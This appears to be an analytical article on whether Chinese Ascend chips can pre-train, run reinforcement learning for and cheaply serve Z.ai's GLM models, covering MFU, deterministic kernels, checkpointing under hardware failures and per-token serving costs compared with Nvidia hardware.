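China Telecom has trained models on Ascend for several years. Its *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a move from 640 Nvidia A100 chips to a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips in Shanghai. China Telecom's latest model family, Xing 4, includes a 285-billion-parameter model that is close in size to GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai has not claimed that it pre-trained GLM-5.3-Flash on Ascend, but the Xing 4 model makes such a claim technically plausible.

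The report doesn't give the MFU, the number of training tokens or the length of the run, but its step times allow a rough estimate of MFU for the 1,024-chip test. In the fastest configuration, a step took 24.5 seconds and processed 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, or about 171,000 tokens per second. By the six-operations rule, each chip did 17 trillion useful operations per second, less than 5% of a peak of 353 trillion.

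That figure understates how well the system performs, because most of the computation on sequences this long is in attention, which the rule doesn't count. In one measured layer, the indexer's two main kernels took 60 of the 115 milliseconds of forward computation. GLM-5 did about 95% of its training on sequences of around 4,000 tokens, where attention takes much less computation.

#### Nvidia chips for comparison

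Nvidia chips can have a low MFU too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300, below Huawei's 30%. But the B300 has a much higher peak, 2.25 PFLOP/s in the version used, so at 21% it does about 470 trillion useful operations a second. A 910C at 30% would do 240 trillion at most. MFU measures how well engineers use a chip, so a slower chip can have a higher MFU and still take longer to do the same training.

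### Why the top-k operator must be deterministic

Pre-training is only part of the job. In reinforcement learning, the inference engine and the training engine also have to agree on the probability of each token in a rollout. To detect mismatches, the GLM-5 team calculates for each token

ρ = probability in the training engine ÷ probability in the inference engine.

Both engines have the same weights at this point, so ρ should be 1. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, the software ignores any token whose ρ is below 0.5 or above 2. For example, if the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the training engine gives it 0.12, ρ is 0.4 and the model learns nothing from that token. Smaller mismatches pass the filter and distort the adjustment.

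The top-k operator, which selects the highest-scoring earlier tokens for GLM-5's sparse attention, adds a source of mismatch. A fast kernel divides the scores among thousands of threads. When several scores tie for the last places, the kernel may keep whichever ones the threads write first, so two runs with identical input can select different tokens. The team doesn't explain what made its kernels unpredictable, but this way of handling ties is a common cause.

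In reinforcement learning, small differences can arise in each of 78 layers and carry over into later layers and tokens, though one different token would rarely matter to a user. These differences made training collapse within a few steps until the team replaced the CUDA kernel with PyTorch's deterministic function. Non-deterministic kernels written in TileLang caused the same problem. In these failures, the model's entropy fell sharply, meaning its answers became much less varied. The team also froze the indexer's weights during reinforcement learning.

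Another solution would be to record the selection during the rollout and reuse it in training. Engineers already do this for the choice of experts, which takes up little space:

- **Experts:** 8 experts × 75 layers × 1 byte = 600 bytes per token
- **Indexer:** 2,048 positions × 78 layers × 4 bytes ≈ 640 KB per token

For a rollout of 100,000 tokens, that would be 60 megabytes for the experts but 64 gigabytes for the indexer, so the GLM-5 team rejected the idea as impractical.

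On Ascend, engineers need a top-k kernel that is just as predictable. Even with one, the two engines can still produce different results if other operations differ, as the Shenzhen institute found. Its team used vLLM-Ascend for rollouts and MindSpeed with Megatron for training, both on Ascend chips. The researchers ran 16 prompts and responses through both engines on 64 Ascend 910C devices and compared the intermediate results layer by layer. Where the results diverged, they gave both engines the same input, which showed whether the operation caused the difference or only magnified an earlier one.

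*SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes two faults in the software for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The engines limited large values differently in one function, and they used different precisions to store a correction that helps choose experts. A tiny difference in that correction can send a token to another expert. The paper reports that fixing both faults kept the training from collapsing.

Teams regularly run checks like these when they move to new hardware. China Telecom's *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) has a chapter on accuracy that covers single operators, whole models and comparisons between different hardware. Yu recommends similar testing for models that only serve users. A GLM team that moved reinforcement learning to Ascend would have to repeat these checks for each new attention design.

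### Rollouts on one kind of chip, training on another

Z.ai doesn't have to move all of reinforcement learning to Chinese chips at once. For agentic tasks, GLM-5's software already runs the inference and training engines on separate devices:

1. The inference engine generates rollouts continuously.
2. When enough are ready, the software sends them to the training engine as a batch.
3. The training engine adjusts the weights.
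4. After a set number of adjustments, it sends the new weights to the inference engine.

Chinese chips could therefore generate rollouts while Nvidia chips update the weights. A rollout of 100,000 tokens sent to the Nvidia chips is less than a megabyte, with four bytes for each token and four for its probability. The weights sent back are much larger, 744 gigabytes in 8-bit form, but a single connection of 400 gigabits a second could carry them in about 15 seconds. The two groups of chips could even be in different data centers.

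The main difficulty is again numerical. An Ascend 910C would probably generate rollouts with 8-bit integers, while an Nvidia chip would train with floating-point numbers of 16 bits or more. The two engines would round differently and use entirely different kernels, so ρ would stray further from 1. GLM-5's training already tolerated some mismatch, since its rollouts used FP8. How much more mismatch it could tolerate is unknown, and Z.ai is not known to have trained a model with this mix of chips.

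Because the engines run separately, some rollouts are also out of date. A coding task may take so long that the weights change several times before it ends. GLM-5's software records which model versions generated each rollout and discards rollouts that began too long ago. For Xing 4, China Telecom pauses unfinished rollouts, installs the new weights and then resumes the rollouts.

Engineers can also train with fewer rollouts. In an experiment on 128 Ascend chips, the Shenzhen team used each batch of rollouts for up to four rounds of adjustments, correcting for the changes in the model. Over 80 adjustments, the system generated 82.5% fewer tokens and reached the same or slightly better accuracy. The saving may be smaller for GLM, because its training is much broader than the experiment's task of writing programs for planning and scheduling problems.

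Rollouts are well suited to chips that fail fairly often. In slime, each rollout server regularly sends a heartbeat signal to show that it is working. If a server stops or becomes unhealthy, the software removes it and sends its requests elsewhere. The system loses some unfinished rollouts, but the rest of it keeps running.

### Failures, checkpoints and restarts

In pre-training, by contrast, one broken chip can stop the whole job. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 Nvidia GPUs, notes that hardware caused most of them.

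If chips fail independently, the time between failures halves when the number of chips doubles. The table applies Meta's failure rate to clusters of other sizes. The last column assumes, for illustration, that Chinese chips fail three times as often as Meta's.

| Chips | Time between failures at Meta's rate | At three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 1.7 hours |
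| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

To limit the work lost in a failure, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's records. With Muon and 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint takes about eight bytes per parameter, or 6,000 gigabytes for GLM-5. A storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second would save it in a minute. After a failure, engineers or an automatic system replace the faulty server, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

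Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and rare ones waste more work when something breaks. A standard approximation for the best interval is

√(2 × time to save × time between failures).

If 10,000 chips fail at Meta's rate and training pauses for a minute to save each checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is about 25 minutes. Saving then takes 4% of the time, and repeated work takes another 4%. If each restart takes 15 minutes, that adds 5%, for a total loss of 13%. At three times the failure rate, the best interval falls to 14 minutes and the total loss rises to about 29%. The 70-day estimate for GLM-5 would become 80 days in the first case and 99 in the second. Faster restarts would help most, since restarts account for half of the loss in the second case.

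Training is also often slow just after a restart, while the software warms up. This alone reduced Beam's average MFU on Nvidia chips by one-seventh, from 21% to 18%.

A reinforcement learning checkpoint has to contain more than the model. For Xing 4, China Telecom also saves the position in the task list and any finished rollouts that the training engine hasn't used yet. Before saving, the software stops handing out new tasks and waits for the current ones to finish. Otherwise, a restart could lose rollouts or mix up old and new ones.

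There is no known public failure rate for a large Ascend training cluster. In the reports on Pangu and Xing 4, Huawei and China Telecom don't say how many times training was interrupted. The crashes Yu recorded were on a single machine that was serving models, not training them. The lack of figures matters most for clusters of 100,000 chips, where even Nvidia's failure rate would make the simple method above unworkable. Operators would need standby servers and a way to continue without restarting the whole job.

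### DeepSeek's attempt and what has happened since

In the best-known report of failure, the Financial Times wrote in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips had stability problems, slow connections between chips and weaker software.

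Huawei had described training very large models on Ascend chips in both Pangu papers a few months earlier, so the chips could already do this, at least when Huawei ran them. Huawei had also chosen Pangu Ultra MoE's architecture to suit the hardware. DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia chips and trained its V3 model partly in FP8, which the Ascend 910B and 910C don't support natively. That mismatch may explain some of DeepSeek's difficulties, but the Financial Times account doesn't include enough technical detail to tell.

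The evidence has improved since then, most clearly for post-training, where Huawei's claim about DeepSeek's V4 on Ascend is no longer the only evidence. The Shenzhen institute, which isn't part of Huawei or DeepSeek, has adjusted all the parameters of V4 models on a Huawei SuperPoD, first in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) and then in its November report. Its later training raised accuracy on 131 planning and scheduling problems from 38.3% to 50.9%. These experiments are evidence that the software works, but they used far fewer than 10,000 chips, so they aren't evidence that a huge cluster is reliable.

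Xing 4 is the strongest recent evidence on pre-training, because it is a large mixture-of-experts model with sparse attention, trained on more than 8,000 chips. China Telecom says it is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascend. However, Huawei collaborated on Xing 4 and trained the Pangu models itself. None of these reports shows that a company can pre-train a model of this size on Ascend without Huawei's help. Z.ai has worked closely with chipmakers to run GLM-5 on their hardware, and it would probably need at least as much support to train a successor on it.

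## Does serving on Chinese chips cost as little as serving on Nvidia's?

Serving on Chinese chips plausibly costs as little as serving on an older Nvidia chip such as the H100, but probably not as little as serving on Nvidia's newest. Z.ai has not published the numbers needed to settle this, so outsiders have to work from prices, speeds and estimates.

In the launch text, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai says it reached "hardware efficiency and per-token cost comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". A later page of its documentation, *Model Overview*, repeats the claim unchanged. To check it, an outsider would need to know:

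- which chips Z.ai uses and what it pays for them
- how many tokens each chip processes per second, for what mix of requests and at what speed for each user
- how much power the chips draw and how busy they are on average
- which Nvidia chip Z.ai compared them with, and what software that chip ran

Z.ai has published none of this. "Mainstream" could mean the H100, a current chip such as the B200, or the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. "Hardware efficiency" may mean only the share of a chip's peak performance that is used, and a slow chip can match a fast one on that measure.

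### How cost can match when speed doesn't

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. A slower chip can therefore match a faster one's cost per token if it costs proportionally less per hour.

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a very large cloud company pays $1.17 an hour to own and run an H100. Alderson puts the Ascend 910C at about 60% of an H100's speed. If an H100 processes 4,000 tokens per second, a number chosen only for illustration, a 910C would process about 2,400. The power figures below assume that each chip needs 2.5 times its rated power, as in the earlier estimate of 1.5 kilowatts per 910C.

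| | H100 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Power, all included | 1,750 W | 1,500 W |
| Tokens per second per watt | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Cost per hour | $1.17 | $0.70 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.08 | $0.08 |

In this example, the 910C produces 40% fewer tokens per chip than the Nvidia chip and 30% fewer per watt, but each token costs the same if the 910C costs $0.70 an hour. That figure is the break-even cost, not an estimate of what a 910C actually costs.

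The 910C has to be much cheaper to match the serving cost of newer Nvidia chips. The next table uses SemiAnalysis's hourly costs. The B200's speed is the H100's scaled by memory bandwidth, and the figure for Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation, uses Alderson's rough tenfold gap.

| Nvidia chip | Cost per hour | Speed relative to a 910C | Most a 910C could cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | 1.7× | $0.70 |
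| B200 | $1.73 | 4× | $0.43 |
| Rubin (VR200) | $3.61 | 10× | $0.36 |

China Unicom's data center in Xining gives a rough idea of what Chinese chips cost. If its $390 million price covers everything, each of the nearly 23,000 chips cost about $17,000, including its share of the building and network. Over five years, that is $0.39 an hour per chip. Electricity would add about $0.10, for a total of about $0.50 before repairs and financing.

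By this measure, Chinese chips could match the H100 on cost, would come close to the B200 and would be clearly more expensive than Rubin. The measure is crude because the Xining site uses Alibaba's chips, which may be slower or cheaper than Huawei's. SemiAnalysis's costs are also for a huge buyer with free access to Nvidia's products. Z.ai is on the Entity List and would probably pay more for Nvidia capacity, if it could get it, so Chinese chips could più easily match Z.ai's Nvidia costs than an American cloud company's.

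### Tokens per chip in the Ox Alpha test

The only public numbers on the Chinese cluster's output come from the six-day test in August. Spread over 100,000 chips, the test's 62 trillion tokens come to about 1,200 tokens per second per chip. The other reported figures give very different results. The last column assumes 20,000 chips, a low reading of Z.ai's "tens of thousands".

| Reported traffic | 100,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
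|---|---|---|---|
| 62 trillion tokens in six days | 1,200 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| 50 trillion tokens in five days | 1,200 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| 100 trillion tokens a day (almost certainly wrong) | 11,600 | 23,100 | 57,900 |

SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* lists 10,382 tokens per second for AMD's MI355X chip on coding-agent work with GLM-5.2. The better-supported figure puts the Chinese chips at about a ninth of that rate, even though GLM-5.2 uses more than twice as many active parameters as GLM-5.3-Flash. The erroneous figure of 100 trillion tokens a day would put the Chinese chips slightly ahead of the MI355X.

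That ninth is also an unfair measure of the chips, because a benchmark keeps a chip as busy as possible, while Z.ai's chips only handled the requests developers sent. In Huawei's own tests, a 910C processed up to 6,688 prompt tokens per second with a model twice as demanding as GLM-5.3-Flash. The figure of 1,200 therefore measures demand, and the cluster could probably have processed much more.

The total also mixes cached input, new input and output. Cached input takes almost no computation, while output is the most expensive.

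Z.ai hasn't published Ox Alpha's mix of cached, new and output tokens, so its output per chip could differ by a factor of eight for the same total number of tokens. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token when it calculates an average price, according to its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash*. With that mix, each chip would have generated about 120 output tokens per second. In the company's own tests, which consist largely of agentic tasks, output came to only 1.3% of input, and at that ratio each chip would have generated about 15 output tokens per second.

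### The case against parity

Alderson estimates that Chinese hardware produces about five times fewer tokens per watt than Nvidia's. He gets there in three steps:

1. Rubin has about 22 times the 910C's arithmetic, counting 4-bit operations for Rubin and 8-bit for the 910C, and seven times its memory bandwidth. He rounds this to a tenfold gap in throughput.
2. A Rubin chip draws about 2,000 watts and a 910C about 600, so he puts the gap per watt at only two to three times.
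3. He raises this to five. The 910C's smaller memory limits how many users it can serve at once, its software is less mature, and ten times as many chips need more networking and cooling.

The second step holds for bandwidth, where Alderson's figures give a 2.2-fold gap. For arithmetic, they give a 6.6-fold gap, or about 3.3-fold if Rubin is half as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones. The third step is his judgment that five times "feels about right".

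GLM-5.3-Flash weakens parts of that third step. Its cache is about an eighth the size of GLM-5.3's, so a chip with little memory can serve more users at once, and Z.ai wrote an engine specifically for its chips. A chip that is short of memory gains more from a smaller cache than one with plenty, so Alderson's argument that efficient models don't narrow the gap, because Nvidia's customers can use them too, is only partly right here.

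The choice of Rubin as the comparison matters more. On paper, the 910C and the H100 have nearly the same bandwidth and arithmetic per watt. If the 910C ran at 60% of the H100's speed, the H100 would produce about 1.4 times as many tokens per watt, rather than five times as many. Industry sources described a similar gap to the Financial Times in November 2025, saying that Chinese chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to generate the same number of tokens.

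### What cheap electricity can and can't do

Alderson puts electricity at 10–20% of the cost of running an Nvidia cluster. A Chinese cluster that produces a fifth as many tokens per watt would use five times as much electricity per token. If electricity is 20% of Nvidia's cost per token, then at the same electricity price the Chinese cluster would spend as much on electricity alone as Nvidia's entire cost per token, so it could match that cost only if the chips and everything else were free. If electricity is 10%, the Chinese cluster's electricity would come to half of Nvidia's cost per token, and its other costs would have to be about 44% lower than Nvidia's.

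Something like the first case has happened with AMD's chips. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* finds that serving GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens per second for each user is up to five times cheaper per token on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's. Serving on AMD's would still cost more even if the chips were free.

Cheaper electricity makes it easier for Chinese chips to match Nvidia's on cost. The Financial Times also reported that some Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers with Chinese chips, which brought the price to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 9 cents for American industry. If the Chinese operator pays half as much for electricity, it has 50 instead of 0 left for everything else in the first example, and 75 instead of 50 in the second.

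The effect is smaller in dollars. At 1.5 kilowatts, a 910C uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour at the subsidized price and 14 cents at the American one. The 6-cent difference is about a tenth of the $0.50 suggested by the Xining site, so what Z.ai pays for the chips matters much more. Alderson expects electricity to reach about half of the total bill, but this assumes that the hardware costs no more per token than Nvidia's. If it costs more, electricity's share is smaller.

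Z.ai has not disclosed where its serving cluster is, so nobody outside the company knows which price it pays. A subsidy would shift part of the cost to a local government without reducing the total.

### The case for parity

According to 龙, SemiAnalysis drew attention to the claim on X on the day of the launch, writing that the chips' efficiency and cost per token now rivaled Nvidia's and that this was the second test of Nvidia's software advantage in two days. The first was the announcement of OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño.

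This comment from SemiAnalysis, a serious authority on chip costs, restated Z.ai's claim without adding any measurement. The firm's published list of hourly costs covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none from China. SemiAnalysis appears to have believed the traffic figure of 100 trillion tokens a day, which would have made the cluster look about ten times as productive as it was.

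There are better reasons to take the claim seriously. Z.ai designed the model for cheap inference and tuned one inference engine to it, whereas most companies with Nvidia chips run general-purpose engines. The Chinese chips also only need to be moderately cheap to match an H100 on serving cost. Finally, Z.ai served a popular model on them for days, then sold it at a very low price.

The company had a reason to present its results favorably, though. Its shares rose more than 12% after the announcement, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*. The comparison also reflects August's software and may be out of date by December, because vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash* has since added an option that increases output on Nvidia's H200 by 22–44%.

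### Prices for the same model

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and halved these prices for the first two weeks. Z.ai's own price has since stayed at the launch level, according to Artificial Analysis's page *GLM-5.3-Flash*. In China, Z.ai charged 0.8 yuan (about $0.12) for input and 2.8 yuan (about $0.42) for output at launch, 晚点LatePost reports.

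Some outside hosts charge the same as Z.ai. Cloudflare, an American company that is very unlikely to use Chinese accelerators, lists the same prices, including $0.03 for cached input. Others charge far less. On October 12, *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed 35 providers, with input from $0.032 and output from $0.20. By November 14, the model's listed prices on OpenRouter had fallen to $0.04 for input and $0.08 for output, according to overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026). The article lists those prices under Z.ai's name, but they are probably the cheapest host's. Vercel, which, like OpenRouter, passes requests on to several hosts, lists the same two figures as its lowest prices in *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

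| Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, international | $0.15 | $0.50 |
| Z.ai, in China at launch | $0.12 | $0.42 |
| Cloudflare | $0.15 | $0.50 |
| Lowest listed on October 12 | $0.032 | $0.20 |
| OpenRouter listing on November 14 | $0.04 | $0.08 |

Most of the cheapest hosts don't say which chips they use. Some store the weights in 4 bits, which suggests recent Nvidia or AMD hardware and makes their product slightly different from Z.ai's 8-bit version. Still, these prices are evidence against Z.ai having a cost advantage. They are equally consistent with Z.ai paying about the same per token as a host with Nvidia's newest chips or considerably more.

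The price of GLM-5.3-Flash is higher than the measured cost of serving the much larger GLM-5.3 on Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* puts that cost at $0.03 to $0.04 per million tokens on the GB300, counting cached input, new input and output together. Artificial Analysis calculates an average price of $0.10 per million tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash from its assumed token mix, but its test results imply about $0.055 for agents. An average agent task costs $0.58 and uses roughly 10.4 million input tokens and about 133,000 output tokens (42.7 minutes at 52 tokens per second).

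GLM-5.3-Flash should cost less than half as much to run as GLM-5.3, so perhaps 1.5 cents on a GB300. Z.ai could spend three times that without losing money at its price of 5.5 cents.

### What a price says about cost

A price is an upper limit on cost only if the seller isn't losing money, and Z.ai still reported a loss for the first half of 2026. It had a good reason to sell cheaply just after DeepSeek's price increase. LatePost notes that inference has high margins, excluding research and the purchase of computing power. Once the chips are installed, a company can gain by selling at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if it never recovers the cost of the hardware.

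Z.ai's price list shows that price follows cost only loosely. Z.ai charged different prices for the same model in China and abroad, then halved both for two weeks. It charges ten times as much for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.3-Flash, though GLM-5.3 has only 2.2 times the active parameters and eight times the cache per token.

At the test traffic's rate of 1,200 tokens per second, a chip processes 4.3 million tokens an hour. If users had paid the list price, an average of 5.5 to 10 cents per million tokens, each chip would have brought in $0.24 to $0.43 an hour. That is less than the $0.50 an hour a Chinese chip might cost. Z.ai would break even at about 1,400 to 2,500 tokens per second per chip, which it could reach with more traffic or fewer chips. That rate is probably well within the hardware's capacity, but cost per token depends as much on how heavily the cluster is used as on which chips it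 contains.

All About Industries describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as about 40 times as expensive, but that gap reflects differences in the models and in the companies' margins, so it doesn't show how serving costs compare between Chinese and Nvidia chips. American hosts sell GLM-5.3-Flash at the same low price without Chinese chips.

### The speed of Z.ai's service

Z.ai's API is slow. Artificial Analysis measured 52 output tokens per second, including the wait for the first one. An average task took GLM-5.3-Flash 42.7 minutes, against a median of 13.8 for comparable models. It used only about 17% more output tokens than the median model, so most of the difference comes from speed. Alderson also finds Z.ai's API noticeably slower than Western hosts serving the same weights.

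Not every host is faster. ModelIndex.ai, which uses its own method, reports 111 tokens per second for one host with 4-bit weights, but 47 and 34 for two cheaper hosts. On four GB300s with 64 simultaneous users, vLLM's developers measured about 12 milliseconds per token, or around 83 tokens per second for each user, not counting the wait for the first token.

Serving more users at once makes each token cheaper but each user wait longer, so an operator may accept low speed to save money. SemiAnalysis therefore compares chips only at the same speed per user, as its *GLM 5.3 744B* explains. Otherwise a chip could look better because of a throughput it reaches only at an unusably slow speed. The chosen speed also strongly affects the result. With GLM-5.3, the GB300's cost advantage over the MI355X grows from about threefold at 122 tokens per second to about fivefold at 140.

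Z.ai doesn't specify the speed at which its claim holds. If its chips match Nvidia's cost at around 50 tokens per second, they could still be much more expensive at 150. The company sells a faster version, GLM-5.3-FlashX, which reaches up to 200 tokens per second according to OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 FlashX*. But Z.ai hasn't disclosed whether FlashX runs on Chinese chips or what it costs to serve, so its speed isn't yet good evidence for the Chinese hardware.
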